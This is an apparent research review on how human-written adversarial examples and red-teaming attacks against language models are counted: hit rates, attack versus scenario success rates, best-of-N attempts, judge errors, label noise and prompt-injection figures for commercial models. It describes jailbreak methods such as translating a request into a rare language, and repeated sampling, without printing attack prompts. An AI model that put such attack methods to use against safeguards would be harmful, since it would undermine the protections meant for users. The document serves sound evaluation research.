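# When human-written adversarial examples stop working against stronger models

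## What a hit rate measures and why it falls

An adversarial example is an input designed to make an AI model fail. Human-written examples include sentences that a classifier mislabels, questions that a model answers wrongly, and requests that get a chatbot to give help its rules forbid. Since at least 2019, researchers and companies have paid or invited people to write such inputs. They judge the model under attack, called the target model, by the hit rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed.

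Hit rates tend to fall as target models improve. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues observed in *Dynabench* (2021) that "creating model-fooling examples is not as easy as it used to be". A rate can also fall because the writers had less skill or fewer tries, or because the rules barred the tricks that work. And it can stay misleadingly high, for example when the people who check the answers make mistakes.

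### Why people write inputs that make models fail

People write adversarial examples partly to measure how good models are. Fixed test sets become less useful for this as models improve. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, saturated within a year of its release, although the top-scoring models still failed on simple examples. Kiela and colleagues therefore built Dynabench, a web platform where people attack live models. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a person can see the model's answer, adjust and try again. A better model should make fewer errors against such a person.

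A second purpose is training. Developers add the failures to the training data, train a new model, and have the writers attack it again. Researchers call this loop dynamic adversarial data collection. The hit rate determines how much hard data a day of writing produces.

Developers also want to find dangers before release. They hire expert red-teamers, people skilled or experienced in making models fail, and some firms run prize competitions. Some of the results appear in the documents that accompany a model. With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the lowest attack rate yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips hidden instructions into what the model reads. When the aim is to find dangers, a single serious failure can matter more than any percentage. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) accept that much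 red teaming is meant to show that a failure is possible, not to measure how often it happens. Their complaint is about the rates that people do publish and compare.

### One attempt, from instruction to payment

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested whether language models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. They recruited three professional linguists for each language and asked them to write sentences that would trick a model into misjudging their grammar. About half the sentences were to be correct and half were to contain an indisputable error. The linguists typed each sentence into a web app, which tested it on five models and reported which ones had erred. One Finnish sentence, meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, but three of the five models accepted it.

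A sentence qualified if it tricked at least two of the five models. The other two linguists for that language then checked it without seeing which models it had tricked, and it was removed if either objected. Burkert and colleagues paid only for sentences that qualified, which gave the writers a reason to submit doubtful ones. The linguists rejected about one in six of the qualifying sentences.

Projects vary these steps. In *Adversarial NLI*, an early project with crowdworkers (people who do short tasks through an online labour platform), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) let a writer keep trying on the same passage until the model erred or the tries ran out. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a stricter bonus, paid only if the example fooled the model and passed a label check by other workers. That seems the better incentive, because a writer gains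 nothing from a mislabelled example that only appears to fool the model.

A grammar question has a right answer, but an attack on a chatbot needs a judge to decide whether the reply amounts to forbidden help. The judge may be an expert, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

### Ways of counting

Five measures recur. Kiela and colleagues call the first one the validated model error rate.

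| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified error rate | Examples that the target gets wrong and that other people confirm are correctly labelled, divided by all examples written | The effort behind each example, and how serious or varied the errors are |
| Attack success rate | Successful attacks divided by all attempts against a target | Whether successes spread across many requests or cluster on a few |
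| Scenario success rate | Test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, divided by all scenarios | How many attempts each scenario received |
| Number of tries | Attempts before a confirmed failure | Passages on which the writer gave up, and the length of a try |
| Time per confirmed failure | Writing time divided by confirmed failures | Checking time, writers' training and preparation |

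The attack and scenario rates are easy to confuse, and published papers often call both "attack success rate". Suppose attackers make 20 attempts on each of 50 scenarios and succeed 10 times, each time in a different scenario. The attack success rate is 1% and the scenario success rate is 20%. Both figures are correct, but they give readers quite different impressions of the target.

The average number of attempts per hit is the inverse of the hit rate. If an attempt takes 60 seconds and 20% of attempts succeed, a writer needs five attempts, or 5 minutes, per hit on average. At a hit rate of 2%, the writer needs 50 attempts and 50 minutes. The time per hit rises fastest when the hit rate is already low. The fall from 20% to 10% adds only 5 minutes per hit, while the fall from 4% to 2% adds 25. A late halving of the hit rate may therefore add enough writing time to end a project, even though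 an early halving can make little difference.

The 5-minute case is realistic for an early target. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), in which people wrote questions about images, reports about five tries and four minutes for each question that fooled the model. The 50-minute case is probably optimistic, because each attempt takes longer once the easy tricks stop working. Checking the examples also costs money. Kiela and colleagues estimated that an *Adversarial NLI* example cost about $1.00 to create and validate, compared with about $0.50 for one from an ordinary dataset for the same task, and they expected costs to rise in later rounds.

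### Many tries at a small chance

A target that resists nearly every attempt can still fail if there are enough attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At an attack success rate of 0.5%, that chance is about 39% for 100 attempts and about 92% for 500.

Real attempts are not independent, because a person reads the last reply before writing the next attack. Later attempts may be better, or may only repeat an idea that has already failed. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose the 0.5% average comes from a target on which attacks never succeed for 90% of requests and succeed 5% of the time for the other 10%. After 100 attempts on each request, attackers have succeeded on just under 10% of requests, and another 400 attempts on each hardly change that, whereas the formula predicted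 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this variation into its estimates. It assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−*α*, where *α* depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. In common jailbreak set-ups *α* was often below 1, so making ten times as many attempts cuts that share by less than a factor of ten. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The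 ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

Published figures for commercial models also depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong injection attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%. The gap is small at ten attempts and large at a hundred, as one would expect if some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

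A rate of zero needs the same care. VentureBeat reported that an injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). The result also applies only to that setting. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Other attackers may also succeed where one group has repeatedly failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed injection attempts in another case offered no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

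### How wrong labels crowd out real errors

Suppose 5% of examples have a wrong label, and the model answers all of them correctly, so each is counted as a model error. If the model truly errs on another 20% of examples, the apparent error rate is 25%, and 80% of the apparent errors are genuine. If the model improves until it truly errs on only 2%, the apparent rate is 7%, and only about 29% of the apparent errors are genuine. The true error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the apparent rate has fallen by a factor of less than four. Most of the "failures" collected as training data at that point are the writers' labeling mistakes.

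In adversarial writing, the share of wrong labels may rise above 5%. A writer who is wrong about the answer gets an apparent hit when the model is right. As the model improves, being wrong becomes one of the easier ways to get an apparent hit, and paying writers for apparent hits would favour these examples.

Audits of ordinary benchmarks show that many apparent model failures can be faults in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older test sets. On most of them, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95%, roughly 5% of the questions had errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from three public-source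 benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Of 152 cases, 148 were due to a faulty question, a faulty reference answer or a grader that had marked a correct answer wrong, and the other four were errors by the model.

Some of the remainder is genuine, though. Vendrow and colleagues found real failures among the bad labels, including a simple question about whether a pen or the coffee it stirred "got full of ink", which most of the models they tested got wrong. Having other people confirm hits matters more as the hit rate falls, and it takes up a growing share of the effort behind each genuine hit.

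### What moves a hit rate besides the target

The hit rate can depend heavily on the writers' skill. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a university team of linguists and computer scientists who entered a contest to fool a question-answering model. They listed linguistic phenomena that might confuse the model, tested them in a pilot and used the best ones in their official entry of 100 questions. The model got 62% wrong, pending validation by the organisers. A year earlier, Kiela and colleagues had reported about 34% for question answering on the same platform, though with different writers and rounds, and possibly a different version of the model.

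The contest rules also raised the team's hit rate. The team spent 5 to 10 minutes on a passage, skipped passages that looked unpromising and wrote several questions on good ones. Equally skilled writers who have to take every passage they receive will score lower. Burkert and colleagues made a high hit rate harder to reach by excluding contested usages and letting each writer use a particular error in at most two sentences, so that nobody could find one weakness and repeat it for pay.

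Feedback helps writers revise their attempts. Nie and colleagues showed workers the probability the model assigned to each label, so workers could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. Pay presumably matters too, but its effect is hard to isolate because Nie and colleagues raised payments as the rounds became harder, so pay and the target model changed together.

The judge and the number of tries can affect a hit rate more than all of this does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help that its rules forbid. One method translates the request into a less common language. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted this method as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing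 the answers were put the figure at 2.7%. On one of the target models, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help.

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of tries for two of the methods. One method had led the other by 64% to 32%, but after the change it trailed by 16% to 66%. The target and the language-model judge stayed the same.

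### When two rates may be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that are sensible to compare, which depends on the goals, the attackers' resources and the rule for deciding when attempts count as a success. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to measure.

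The first condition fails more often than one might expect. In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second drew only one. With 392 independent draws, even a 1% chance per draw gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on Llama 2, under a somewhat different judge.

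The second condition can fail even when both targets face the same procedure. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first target's replies, its measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the second's, its measured rate is 60%. The second target looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. The requests can also be flawed. In one category of supposedly forbidden political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one request in ten would clearly break the provider's policy if the model complied.

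By these standards, the figures that AI companies publish cannot be used to rank their models. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic reported prompt-injection tests in four settings, some of them at several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3. Successive rounds within one project are easier to compare, since the task and the checking procedure can stay much the same. Even then, Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model only by assuming that the writers stay equally good and the passages equally difficult.

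## Crowdworkers against sentence-inference models

Nie and colleagues built *Adversarial NLI* by asking crowdworkers to write examples that would fool models for natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset to push the limits* (2020) illustrates the three answers with the text "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal". It implies that Socrates is mortal, contradicts the claim that he is immortal and leaves open whether he is a philosopher.

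The items in *Adversarial NLI* are less tidy. One passage is a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. A worker, asked for a sentence that was definitely correct given the report, wrote "The Lamppost was stationary." The model classified the sentence as neither supported nor contradicted by the report. The worker explained that lampposts don't typically move, and two other workers agreed that the sentence was definitely correct.

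Models had already scored well on ordinary NLI datasets, partly by taking shortcuts. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, cite an earlier finding about SNLI, a large dataset of text pairs in which the first text is an image caption. A simple classifier that saw only the second text got 67% of the answers right, about twice the rate of guessing, because the people who wrote those texts had habits, such as using negation when they wanted a contradiction. Adversarial writers can look for sentences on which such shortcuts fail.

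### Three rounds against improving models

Nie and colleagues gave each worker a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked for a sentence that fitted the label but fooled the model. Workers had up to five tries per passage in round 1 and up to ten in rounds 2 and 3. When the model got the label wrong, two other workers checked the writer's label, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The checkers could overrule the writer. Base pay rose each round, and writers received a bonus only for model errors that the checkers confirmed.

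For round 1, Nie and colleagues used BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, as the target and trained it on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added the round 1 examples and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to the training data. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each try, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For round 3, they trained new copies with the round 2 examples added. The passages in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia. Round 3 also included news, fiction, how-to articles, and transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates.

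| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all texts | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Confirmed share of apparent errors | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean time per verified example | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

The verified error rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, then rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages, the rate kept falling, from 8.07% to 6.92%. Those passages made up about a fifth of the round 3 examples, so the rate on the other texts must have been around 9%. The model had been trained on less adversarial data of those kinds, and workers could presumably find tricks with those texts that Wikipedia passages did not allow.

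The adversarial training data may not explain all of the large fall between rounds 1 and 2, because RoBERTa also replaced BERT at that point. The round 1 test set gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. It consists entirely of confirmed errors by BERT, so BERT scored zero on it by construction. RoBERTa scored 47.6% after training on SNLI and MNLI alone, 54.0% with FEVER added, and 68.7% with the round 1 examples as well. The switch of model therefore seems to account for much of the gain. Some of the 47.6% reflects selection, though, since almost any other model would correctly label some of the examples BERT got wrong.

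The fall of about one-seventh on Wikipedia passages between rounds 2 and 3 is a cleaner measure of the effect of another round of adversarial data, because the types of model and text stayed the same.

Both the tries and the times in the table understate the work behind each verified error. At a verified error rate of 18.33%, workers wrote between five and six examples for each verified error, and at 8.07% they wrote about twelve. The reported means of 3.4 and 6.4 tries are much lower, probably because they leave out many attempts on passages that never produced a verified error. The higher limit on tries in round 2 also raised the mean, since workers in round 1 had to stop after five.

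Workers took no longer per try as the target model improved. Dividing mean time by mean tries gives about 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 44 in round 3. Each error took longer to find because workers needed more tries. If unsuccessful tries took as long as successful ones, each verified error took a little over 5 minutes of writing in round 1 and between 11 and 12 minutes in round 2.

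### Half of the apparent errors went unconfirmed

The checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about 49% in round 2. Confirmed errors per 100 examples fell by 56%, while unconfirmed ones fell by only 25%, from 11.4 to 8.5. One would expect this if writers' mistakes persist while the model's real errors become rarer.

Nie and colleagues also compared models trained on confirmed errors with models trained on the same number of unconfirmed ones. Training on confirmed errors worked much better, and by the later rounds the models trained on unconfirmed errors did no better than chance.

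A label can be doubtful even when checkers confirm it. One round 3 passage says that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing in a survey. The worker wrote that he gave *some* of it and labelled this a contradiction, and both checkers agreed. The model predicted that the passage implied the sentence. In ordinary conversation "some" suggests "not all", so the worker's label is defensible. But in logic "all" implies "some" whenever there is anything to share, so the model's answer is correct. The checks show that a few other people read the sentence as the writer did, which is probably good enough for most items. An expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable.

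The same review tracked which tricks worked. Reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, appeared in 38% of round 1 examples and 32% of round 2 examples. One worker wrote that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old, which was true in 2019 because the film came out in 1978 and its remake in 2004. The share was much lower in round 3, though Nie and colleagues give it as 10% in one place and 17% in another. Wordplay became more common, as did inferences that depend on synonyms, negation or comparison. The models may have improved at reasoning about numbers, but the change of texts is also a likely cause, since Wikipedia articles often open with dates.

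### Twenty rounds with a control group

*Adversarial NLI* had no control group, so changes in pay, passages or the workers' experience could also have affected the error rate. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues addressed this by running three groups of workers in parallel for 20 rounds. The first group wrote sentences without seeing any model. The second wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed. The third started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after each round on everything the group had written so far.

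Each group wrote 550 examples per round for 20 rounds, or 11,000 in total, and nobody could join more than one group. Each round took about a day. All groups worked on the same ten passages from old books, and the task had only two answers, that the passage implied the sentence or that it did not. With so few passages, a model could improve quickly, so the 20 short rounds might stand in for years of collecting data on a larger scale.

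The share of examples that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly level over the 20 rounds, with some variation because different workers took part. The share that fooled the updated model fell. The difference is good evidence that retraining caused the fall, because workers who had grown tired or run out of things to write about the ten passages should have found fewer errors in the fixed model too.

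Sentences written against the updated model also became more grammatically complex over the rounds, while those from the other two groups stayed about the same. Over the whole project, sentences averaged 12.1 words against the updated model, 10.9 against the fixed one and 10.1 with no model.

The examples written without a model also show how many doubtful labels to expect from ordinary crowdwork. Wallace and colleagues kept an example only if three checkers agreed on its label or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. They discarded 30% of the examples written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one. Ordinary crowdwork under a strict check thus accounts for most of the discarded adversarial examples, and trying to fool a model added only 5 to 7 percentage points. The *Adversarial NLI* percentages look worse because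 they cover only examples on which the model and the writer disagreed.

### Do the harder examples produce better models?

A falling error rate shows only that people find it harder to fool the retrained model. To find out whether the model had become better at anything else, Wallace and colleagues wrote a separate test of roughly 1,000 sentences on the same ten passages, with the help of five other researchers. They wrote the sentences without a model to fool, and people got 93.2% of the answers right.

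After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary examples was ahead. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial examples kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on examples from the updated group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. The best model of this kind scored 84.4%, still well below human accuracy. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value because a small number helped as much as many ordinary ones.

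Part of the benefit was specific to the model that the workers had attacked. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on each of the three sets, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary examples, 84.6% with the fixed group's and 85.8% with the updated group's. The ranking was the same, but the updated set produced only about 16% fewer errors than the ordinary set, compared with 26% fewer for the attacked model.

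An earlier experiment was more discouraging. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool the model BERT, some tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the rest wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions, and the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so workers who fooled it with all five doubled their pay. The project involved 741 question writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

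Training on the adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial tests. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time on an earlier test that people had written to fool RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of twelve datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on six of them.

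One cause may be that workers avoid what the model does well. The questions that fooled BERT included only 50 that began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them, and a model trained on their questions gets fewer examples of a common type.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that successful attacks alone were less useful for training than a mix of successful and failed ones. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 23.5% after training only on questions that had fooled it, 30.3% after training on a random sample of all the questions from the same workers, and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions. They concluded that the process of trying to fool a model may matter more than success. Wrong labels may also have made the successful attacks less useful, since workers earned the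 bonus whenever the model's answer was marked wrong, and other people checked only about a fifth of the questions.

Wallace and colleagues designed their longer project partly as a reply. They suspected that a single round was too short for adversarial data to improve results on non-adversarial tests. Their results support this on the ten passages, and the early lead for ordinary data fits what Kaushik and colleagues had seen. But the number of rounds cannot fully explain the results, because the examples written against the fixed model, which amount to one very long round, also beat the ordinary ones by the end. It may have mattered more that the workers wrote hundreds of examples for each passage and that the test used the same passages.

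The twenty-round project found neither the harm on outside data that Kaushik and colleagues reported nor any benefit. On two outside NLI tests, the final models from all three groups scored about the same as one another and as the starting model. The case for adversarial data is therefore fairly strong when the model will face more of the same material, but weak otherwise.

### Why progress can stall even if people find every error

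Crowdworkers miss many of a model's errors. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask what would happen if crowdworkers missed none. In their idealised process, people return a perfect sample of the current model's errors after every round. Developers mix this sample with the earlier data and train a new model, which errs on at most a small share *ε* of the mixture. At the end, the answer for each input is decided by a majority vote of all the models.

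If *ε* is zero, three rounds are enough for the majority of the models to be right about every input. No model repeats an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three is wrong about any input.

Suppose *ε* is 5%. The first model errs on 5% of all inputs, and these errors make up half of the next training mixture. The second model may err on 5% of that mixture, and in the worst case all of its errors fall in that half. It then repeats 10% of the first model's mistakes, so both models are wrong on 0.5% of all inputs. This overlap grows with the square of *ε*. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the starting data resemble the inputs that matter, the error of the majority vote after three rounds is at most of the order of *ε*², compared with *ε* for a single model.

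After that, further rounds may add nothing, because each new batch of errors shrinks the share of the older ones in the mixture. Once there are 20 equal parts, each makes up 5% of the data, so a model can fail completely on one part, in effect losing what it learned in that round, and still meet the 5% standard. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data, there are cases in which the error of the majority vote never falls below *ε*²/8.

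This result covers the worst case, and a real project might do better. To see how often the problem arises, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They kept only the examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. Repeated runs still levelled off above zero error. On the images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad even after more rounds.

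Wrong labels make the problem worse. If the share of inputs with random labels exceeds *ε*, no model can learn those labels, so the inputs keep turning up among the errors and people keep adding them to the training data. Shirali and colleagues show that such inputs can come to make up a substantial part of the mixture. Independent checks should help, but they will not catch sentences like the one about Greg, where the checkers share the writer's reading.

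Shirali and colleagues offer a way past the *ε*² barrier. Developers run the three-round process three times, each time starting from data that include the errors of the earlier combined models, and then let the three combined models vote. This reduces the error to the order of *ε*³ but takes nine rounds of human work.

The theory leaves out how hard it is to find errors, which the hit rate measures. A project can therefore end because people no longer find enough errors, or because the model stops improving overall even though they still find them. The twenty-round project shows signs of both. The updated model became harder to fool, and the researchers stopped at round 20 because accuracy was levelling off at about 9 points below human accuracy. The theorem does not apply directly to this project because the researchers retrained a single model and did not use a vote.

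### What later scores on the old test sets show

Facebook AI claimed in 2020 that repeated rounds would make the task "impossible to saturate". The original test sets have stayed difficult for longer than most. Guessing would score about 33% on Round 3, the hardest. RoBERTa scored 44.4% on it in 2019 after training on all three rounds, slightly more than the 42.8% scored by a version that saw only the second text in each pair.

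In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on the round 3 development set, a companion to the test set. None exceeded 70%, even with worked examples in the prompt. These were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants.

In 2026, Boufouss and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on NLI data to test whether it could work from a list of simple facts extracted from the texts. It scored 48.0% on round 2 and 44.9% on round 3. A version that read the texts themselves did 9 to 14 points better, which implies 54–59% on round 3 and 67–72% on round 1. The round 1 range is slightly below the 73.8% that RoBERTa had scored seven years earlier.

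None of these is a leading model in 2026, and developers have shown little interest in the test. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper reported a score on any NLI benchmark.

Low scores on such tests can also reflect the labelling conventions more than a model's ability. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, label 2,000 SNLI pairs. It got only 76.8% right, although SNLI is the easier dataset and the tiny Qwen model scored about 92% on it after training. About three-quarters of the larger model's errors were on contradictions. It labelled only 47.5% of the contradictions correctly, compared with 95.8% of the open cases, and Jayaweera and colleagues describe a bias towards the "left open" answer. SNLI's labels rely on a lot of everyday inference, for example that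 a woman with "a very big grin" has not been shot. A cautious reader might say that the text leaves this open, but training on SNLI teaches a model which inferences the labels rely on.

A model may have seen the test items during training. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) mentions reported overlap between *Adversarial NLI* and the training data of language models. Madaan and colleagues checked two models they trained themselves and found little sign that such overlap had raised the scores.

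Even a perfectly clean score would be weak evidence of how often people could fool the model today. The test sets contain only examples that fooled BERT or RoBERTa in 2019, and the workers never saw a later model's answers. In the original project, the kind of RoBERTa model that workers faced in round 3 got 55.7% of the round 2 test set wrong, but only 6.92% of the new examples that workers wrote about Wikipedia passages were verified errors. The test set is much harder because it leaves out failed attempts.

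A model might also get every old item right and still fail on a kind of example that nobody had reason to try on RoBERTa. Measuring this would take a new round in which people write examples against the current model and others check their labels.

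## Crowdworkers against reading-comprehension models, with and without a writing assistant

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question about a passage by copying a span of its text. In 2020 and 2021, Max Bartolo and a changing group of colleagues ran three studies in which crowdworkers tried to write questions that such models would get wrong. In the first study, workers beat the weakest model 59.4% of the time. In the third, they beat a much stronger model 1.86% of the time, and the researchers tested whether a writing assistant could raise that rate.

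### Three targets of increasing strength

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, gave workers short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a widely used dataset of crowdsourced questions. A worker typed a question and highlighted the answer, and the model gave its own answer. A program measured the overlap between the two answers as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. An overlap above 40% counted as a win for the model, so "New York City" would match "New York". Workers kept trying until they beat the model, and the researchers saved only the successful questions.

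The 40% overlap rule misses some real errors. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) asked a later model what Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The two answers overlap by 73%, so the wrong film was counted as correct.

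The researchers in the 2020 study targeted BiDAF, a 2017 model that predates large pretrained language models, followed by BERT and RoBERTa. They trained all three on SQuAD and collected 12,000 successful questions against each.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
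| Successful questions that other people could answer | 87.95% | 85.41% | 82.63% |
| Rough verified error rate (product of the two rows above) | 52% | 40% | 36% |
| Mean time for a task of up to five successes | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |

From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the unchecked hit rate fell by about 26% and the rough verified rate by about 30%. The check was loose, since a question in the validation or test set passed if at least one of three other workers gave a matching answer. Bartolo and colleagues point out that it can also reject valid questions that are hard. The share of questions that passed fell from 88% to 83%, which may therefore mean that workers wrote more faulty questions or that they wrote harder ones. Harder questions are probably at least part of the reason, since a randomly chosen checker also scored lower on the RoBERTa questions that had passed (73.7%) than on the BiDAF ones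 (78.5%).

Workers received $2.00 per task whichever model they faced, which comes to about $13 an hour against BiDAF and about $10 against BERT or RoBERTa. Workers facing a stronger model could at best work harder for lower hourly pay, and some may have preferred to stop.

The researchers examined 100 questions from each dataset and found that the kinds of questions changed too. In 57% of the ordinary SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word, compared with 8% of those that beat BiDAF. Against stronger models, workers relied more on outside knowledge and on combining several facts. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions that beat BiDAF but only 1% of those that beat BERT and 3% of those that beat RoBERTa, presumably because the newer models were better at answering comparisons.

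Some questions fooled a model only because of chance variation in its training. Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. RoBERTa's test set contained only questions that the original model had failed, but the copies gave exactly the right answer to about 16% of them. The figure was 19% for BERT and 12% for BiDAF. A project that rotates several copies during writing, as *Adversarial NLI* did, should collect fewer examples that fool a model by chance.

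The resulting test sets are also slightly unfair to the type of model that workers attacked. After training on all the questions, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa (54.2% to 52.7%), while RoBERTa scored higher on those written against BERT (65.1% to 62.2%). Sam Bowman made this objection more generally in a talk summarised in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), arguing that adversarially collected questions are useful for training and finding failures, but that as fixed benchmarks they penalise models similar to the current best ones.

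Questions written against a weak model kept most of their value as training data. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1% on the questions written against it. Training instead on 10,000 questions that had beaten BiDAF raised this to 39.9%, almost as high as the 41.0% from training on questions that had beaten RoBERTa itself. The BiDAF questions also lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD questions less, from 82.8% after ordinary training to 80.0%, compared with 72.1% after training on the RoBERTa set. Researchers who mainly want training data may therefore do better to collect questions against a weaker model, which is easier to beat.

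### Machine-written training questions halve the hit rate

Adversarial questions written by people are expensive, so in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used a model to generate more. They trained BART, a text-generating model, to write a question when given a passage and an answer, using the 30,000 training questions from the 2020 study and 10,000 ordinary ones. A second model picked out likely answers in each passage, and BART wrote a question for each answer.

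Generated questions, especially complicated ones, often fail to match their intended answers. In a sample of 30 from the best version of the generator, 93.3% were valid, compared with 70–77% in samples from versions trained on only one set of adversarial questions. The researchers therefore had six question-answering models answer every question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept it. Otherwise, if at least two agreed, the researchers used the answer those models agreed on. They discarded the remaining questions.

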